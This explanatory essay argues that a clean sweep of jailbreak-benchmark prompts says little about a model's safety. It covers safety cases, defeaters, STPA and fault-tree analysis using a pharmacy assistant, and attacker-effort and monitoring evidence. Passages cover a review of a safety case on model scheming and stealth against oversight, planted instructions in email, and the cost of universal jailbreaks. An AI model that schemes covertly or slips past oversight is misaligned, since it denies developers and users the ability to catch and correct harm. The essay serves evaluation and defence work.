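A compliance claim should describe the judge in its own sentence, because a completely clean result can be a warning sign. At its 29.7% false alarm rate, the judge in the draft MLCommons jailbreak benchmark would have flagged about 356 of 1,200 acceptable replies. A judge that flags none is either much more accurate or much more lenient, and a reader needs its miss rate to know which.

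Dates and version numbers matter because developers update models and system prompts after release. If the company gives version 3.2 access to email in October, the September claim will still be accurate, but it will no longer describe the product customers are using.

If three paragraphs are too long for marketing material, a shorter version can still be honest: "In September 2026, an automated judge found no violations in the model's responses to 1,200 direct English requests across the 12 AILuminate hazards. We have not yet tested disguised requests, long conversations, other languages or tools." This is less reassuring than "tested safe", but a customer who plans to connect the model to an email account can see that the company has not tested that use.

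## What a complete sweep supports in a safety argument

A compliance claim may cover only what a developer did, but someone deciding whether to release a model also needs reasons to think it is safe enough. In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, engineers set out those reasons in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks.

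### An argument over harm categories

The writer of a safety case starts with a top claim and divides it into subclaims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, recommend adding a side-claim at each step to explain why the parts are enough to establish the whole. The developer who ran 1,200 direct English prompts might write:

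- Top claim: The model is acceptably safe as a chat assistant, because each listed harm is controlled.
  - Claim 1: The risk that the model assists violent crime is controlled. Evidence: 100 prompts, no violations.
  - Claims 2 to 12: The same for the other 11 AILuminate hazards, with the same kind of evidence.
  - Side-claim A: The 12 hazards include every harm that could make the model unacceptably dangerous.
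  - Side-claim B: If the model passes 100 direct prompts for a harm, that harm is controlled along every route to it.

To conclude from a complete sweep that a model is safe, a developer must also assume that the sweep covers every relevant hazard and that the model's responses to direct prompts show how it will respond to other inputs. The sweep supports neither assumption. Prompts about 12 hazards provide no evidence about a thirteenth, such as loss of control over the model, and direct prompts provide little evidence about how the model responds to planted text. Developers who report a sweep rarely write these assumptions down, which makes them easy to overlook.

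Barrett and Fox's team also show how doubt about one step limits confidence in the whole case. If the steps are independent, confidence in the top claim is the product of the confidence in each step:

confidence in top claim = P(claim 1) × … × P(claim 12) × P(side-claim A)

Suppose a reviewer accepts side-claim B and is 99.9% confident in each of the 12 harm claims, but only 60% confident that the list is complete. Confidence in the top claim is then 0.999¹² × 0.6, or about 59%. Testing more prompts could raise it to 60% at most.

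Numerical confidence estimates are better for comparing arguments than for deciding whether to release a model. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews in which 13 of 19 safety practitioners had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence. For a fragment of a cyber safety case with only seven components, Barrett's team needed 99.3% confidence in each component to reach 95% overall.

Some published work states its completeness step openly. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) argue that a hypothetical assistant keeps one class of risk below a set threshold. One of their subclaims is that the assistant could push the risk above that threshold only by helping novices along one particular pathway. They support this subclaim with expert assessment of tests of the model's abilities. Readers can see where the argument depends on the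 experts, even if they disagree with them.

### What reviewers found in a published case

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend). Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. Their report, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), identifies gaps similar to the two side-claims.

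One gap was in the list of risks. The company's safety framework covers misuse, AI research and development, and misalignment, but the reviewers pointed out that it omits combinations of these, such as a malicious user working with a scheming model. It also omits harm from honest mistakes, a risk the company had discussed elsewhere.

The other gap concerned routes to harm. According to the safety case, a misaligned model would need the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause severe harm, because ordinary oversight stops less skilled people. The reviewers cited two accidents in which nobody hid anything. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 a bad software release caused the trading firm Knight Capital to send more than four million orders in 45 minutes and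 lose over $460 million.

The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one, because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Neither accident shows that deliberate sabotage would be equally easy. But both count against the general claim, which the safety case relied on, that people under ordinary oversight cannot do great damage.

The reviewers judged that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that the model lacked stealth on the company's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked stealth in use. A sweep of direct requests that finds no failures likewise gives only weak support to claims about how the model behaves in use.

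It was unclear whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had published it only as research, and the reviewers held it to the stricter standard. They also praised it as unusually explicit and attributed its shortcomings to the state of the field.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a doubt that would undermine part of a safety case if it proved correct. Barrett and colleagues describe three types, and a sweep is open to all of them:

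- A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. A working jailbreak for weapons instructions would rebut the claim that the model never gives them.
- An undermining defeater attacks the quality of the evidence. The developer may have trained the model on the test prompts, or the judge may have missed some violations.
- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but denies that it supports the claim. Every prompt was a direct request, so even a perfect judge's verdicts would not show what happens when someone plants an instruction in an email.

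The undercutting defeater is the hardest to notice because nothing has gone wrong in the test. It does not show that the model is unsafe. But under Assurance 2.0, the method Barrett and Fox's team used, a claim with an unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim of the safety case.

The developer can respond by testing planted text, removing the assistant's access to email, or narrowing the claim to a product without that access. It can also accept a minor doubt as a residual risk, but it must then assess that risk and explain why it is tolerable.

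Developers are badly placed to find their own defeaters, because they are trying to show that the system is safe. Barrett and colleagues recommend three rounds of challenge: by the team, by colleagues who did not write the case, and by outsiders. In one exercise, team members imagine that the safety case has failed and ask what the most likely reason was. As an example of what outsiders can find, Barrett and colleagues cite a review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch.

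The developer also needs to record the doubts and how it answered them. *Defeater Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard format for these records, warns that without transparency a developer can game an audit and project false confidence.

### From an outcome to its causes

Safety engineers also start from outcomes, but they work out how each outcome could occur before they decide what to test. One method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies it to advanced AI in four stages. Suppose, for example, that a pharmacy has a chat assistant that answers questions about medicines. The relevant AILuminate category is specialised advice.

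1. The analysts name the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. The loss is an injured customer. The hazard is that a customer has received a dose that is unsafe for that person.
2. They map who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back. The assistant advises the customer, the customer describes symptoms, a pharmacist reviews some conversations, and the developer sets the system prompt.
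3. They ask how each action could become unsafe. The assistant might give a dose when it should refer the customer to the pharmacist, or give it before asking about other medicines.
4. They work out loss scenarios, the chains of causes that could produce those unsafe actions.

Analysts can also restate each hazard as a rule for the system, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains. Here the rule is that the assistant must never give customers a dose that is unsafe for them. This rule resembles an entry in a harm taxonomy, but the analysts still have to find the ways the assistant could break it, and the table lists four.

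| Loss scenario | Possible control | Does the sweep test it? |
|---|---|---|
| A customer asks for a dose and the model gets it wrong | Check doses against a database | Only if the judge knows the right dose |
| A customer mentions kidney disease, and 60 messages later the model forgets it | Ask about illnesses again before giving a dose | No |
| A search tool finds the leaflet for adult tablets instead of children's syrup | Match the leaflet to the product code | No |
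| The app cuts off the end of a long reply, which contains the warning | Put warnings first | No |

Even the first row is doubtful, because the AILuminate standard requires little more than a disclaimer for specialised advice. A judge might pass a reply that tells the customer to consult a doctor and then gives the wrong dose.

In the last row, the model wrote a correct answer and the app shortened it as its designers intended. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the general point that a loss can follow even when every component operates properly. Testing the model alone could not expose this problem, whatever prompts the tester used.

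A fault tree is an older way to work back from an outcome. The analyst writes the unwanted event at the top and its possible causes underneath, joined by "or" if any one of them is enough and by "and" if they must occur together. Suppose a customer takes an unsafe dose if the assistant gives one and nobody catches the mistake. For simplicity, the tree includes only the first three causes in the table, with invented probabilities for each conversation:

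| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| The model gets a plain question wrong | 0.001% |
| The model forgets an illness | 0.05% |
| The search tool finds the wrong leaflet | 0.02% |
| Nobody catches an unsafe dose | 10% |

For rare causes joined by "or", the probabilities roughly add up. For independent events joined by "and", they multiply:

P(assistant gives an unsafe dose) ≈ 0.001% + 0.05% + 0.02% = 0.071%

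P(customer takes it) ≈ 0.071% × 0.1 = 0.0071%

Eliminating every error on plain questions would let the developer reduce the risk by only 1.4%, while the pharmacy could halve the risk by halving the chance that nobody catches a mistake. The tree therefore shows where more testing or better controls would reduce the risk most, which a list of harm categories cannot do.

Real probabilities for a language model would be much harder to obtain. A tree, like a list of loss scenarios, contains only the causes its author thought of. Causal analysis makes side-claim B easier to examine, because a reviewer can look for a missing cause, but it does not prove that the list of causes is complete.

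### Leaving room for unknown scenarios

The car industry has a standard that addresses this problem directly. ISO 21448 concerns hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle has broken, such as a camera that mistakes a picture on the back of a lorry for a real pedestrian. It sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Engineers confirm that the car copes | Engineers change the design or restrict its use |
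| Unknown | No action needed | Engineers search for these scenarios |

Engineers try to shrink both the known and unknown hazardous areas. They may use simulations and long test drives to look for unknown hazards, and they then have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. That argument still has to cover the unknown area even when the car has passed every test on the list.

A developer could do the same by replacing side-claim A with the weaker claim that the risk from unlisted harms and untested routes is acceptably low. This claim would need its own evidence, such as how long skilled testers searched and how often they were still finding new kinds of failure.

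The method does not transfer perfectly to language models, because developers have no sample of the requests future attackers will write. A carmaker can test on the roads its customers will use.

### Why engineers still begin with outcomes

Starting with a harm taxonomy is sound engineering practice. STPA and fault trees both begin with an outcome, and Feakins and colleagues write that safety management always begins by defining the system and its context and identifying hazards and risks. If nobody has named an unsafe dose as a possible harm, nobody will look for its causes. The mistake is to go straight from the list of outcomes to a set of prompts without analyzing their causes.

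A developer of a general-purpose model has a better excuse for skipping causal analysis than the developer of a single app. It may not know that a pharmacy that uses its model exists, so it cannot diagram that pharmacy's system. A list of outcomes applies to every customer, whereas a causal analysis of truncated warnings applies to one app.

It would help if the developer wrote a safety case for the model and the pharmacy used it in a case for the whole assistant. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that customers would benefit from such component cases, but report that developers of the most advanced models do not currently provide them. A pharmacy with only a table of clean category results would have to work out for itself which routes the developer tested.

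The same study uses the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term "felicitous falsehood" for a simplification that is not quite true but is true enough for its purpose. The claim that "these 12 hazards are all that matter" might be true enough for a homework assistant with no tools, but it would not be for an agent that can move money between bank accounts. A safety case therefore needs to justify its list of hazards for a particular use.

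Causal analysis also takes time, so a developer cannot study every route to each of AIR 2024's 314 categories in detail. The developer can reasonably spend most of that time on the worst potential harms and rely on lighter testing for the rest, as long as the safety case states which harms received which treatment.

### What a sweep can do inside the argument

A sweep is useful for refuting claims. If a safety case includes the claim that the model cannot explain how to make a certain weapon, one correct explanation from the model refutes it. Kaur calculates that a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that a model has a dangerous ability by 1 ÷ ε, where ε is the chance that the procedure would falsely report such a failure. If ε is 5%, the odds rise twentyfold.

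One failure is much weaker evidence against a claim about a rate. Suppose a model fails on either 0.1% or 0.05% of prompts, and the developer runs 520 prompts to find out which. By Kaur's figures, a single failure raises the odds of the 0.1% rate by about half, and a run with no failures lowers them by about a quarter. A safety case that uses the word "controlled" therefore needs to state what failure rate the developer would accept, because otherwise a reader cannot tell whether one failure refutes the claim.

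Repeating a sweep on each new version can also reveal regressions, which are faults that a change introduced. A large regression, such as the 5% fault in the earlier example of a positive control, would almost certainly show up, but smaller ones are harder to detect. According to Kaur, a developer would need about 3,700 prompts per version for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate.

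Comparing a model with its previous version shows only whether it has improved. As FAR.AI points out in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a model can be better than its predecessor and still not be secure.

Sweep results also belong in a hazard log, a record of each hazard and what the organisation has done about it. An entry for defamation with 100 tests and a named person responsible shows that somebody considered the harm. But people can also fill in a log to approve a decision they have already made, which safety engineers call "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues warn that the same could happen with AI safety cases if developers write them only at release.

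Finally, a clean sweep can support a claim about a rate. The safety case can use the 3.3% limit for direct requests calculated earlier, along with its assumptions, in place of "defamation is controlled".

### The evidence that has to stand beside it

The most direct way to look for missing harms and routes is an open-ended search, in which the developer gives skilled testers the product with its usual tools and asks them to find anything that could hurt someone. In the pharmacy, a tester might use the assistant on a small phone and notice the missing warning. The search cannot prove that no harms or routes remain, so the developer should report who searched, for how long and what they found.

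For deliberate misuse, the safety case also needs an estimate of how much effort an attack takes. Clymer and colleagues propose giving red-teamers a set of harmful requests and recording how long they take to get useful answers. Testers who do something that would get a user banned may continue, but the developer adds to their recorded time the time a banned user would need to get a new account.

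Their model then uses this time to adjust an attacker's chance of success:

P_with safeguards(r ÷ Q + E(r)) = P_without safeguards(r ÷ Q)

Here r is the number of requests the attacker needs answered, Q is the number the attacker makes per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the extra time needed to get past the safeguards. An attacker who needs 100 answers and gets five a day finishes in 20 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days, the attacker has the same chance of success after 80 days as after 20 days without them. The safeguards reduce risk to the extent that attackers give up before then.

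FAR.AI measures effort by estimating how much an attacker using its automated toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost at $24 for cyberattack requests to Grok 4.5, and at more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. These figures are for low-effort attackers, and experts could find many more jailbreaks in some models. But the estimates show a difference in security that a sweep of plain requests could easily miss.

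Attacker effort matters most when harm takes many requests over several weeks. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough, or when there are many routes to harm. Attacker effort is irrelevant to the pharmacy, where the customer is not trying to get past any safeguards.

Monitoring after release can catch failures that nobody predicted. If the pharmacist reviewed 1,000 randomly chosen conversations a month, and the assistant gave an unsafe dose in 0.071% of them, the pharmacist would have about a 51% chance of seeing at least one in the first month and an 88% chance within three. This assumes that the pharmacist recognises an unsafe dose, but not that they listed its cause beforehand.

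For misuse, Clymer and colleagues recommend that red-teamers keep looking for new jailbreaks after release and that the developer respond within a month if the risk is heading above the threshold. In a simulation with example figures, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a one-month response would be fast enough, but it would be too slow if an attack could succeed in days.

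Monitoring can also be incomplete. Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer may not be confident of detecting novel, unknown harms and cannot easily assess the risk of missing them. They suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, so that an undetected failure does less damage.

Limits on access can provide some of that resilience, because they may work whatever the cause of a failure. A developer can verify users' identities before giving them access to dangerous abilities, ban accounts that misuse them, or withdraw a feature. The pharmacy could require a pharmacist to approve every dose before the customer sees it. That check could catch an error caused by a forgotten illness, a wrong leaflet or something nobody has thought of, but it would miss a warning that the app cuts off afterwards. A busy pharmacist may also start approving doses without reading them, so the pharmacy would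 need to test the check as well as the model. It could occasionally insert a wrong dose in a test conversation to see whether the pharmacist catches it.
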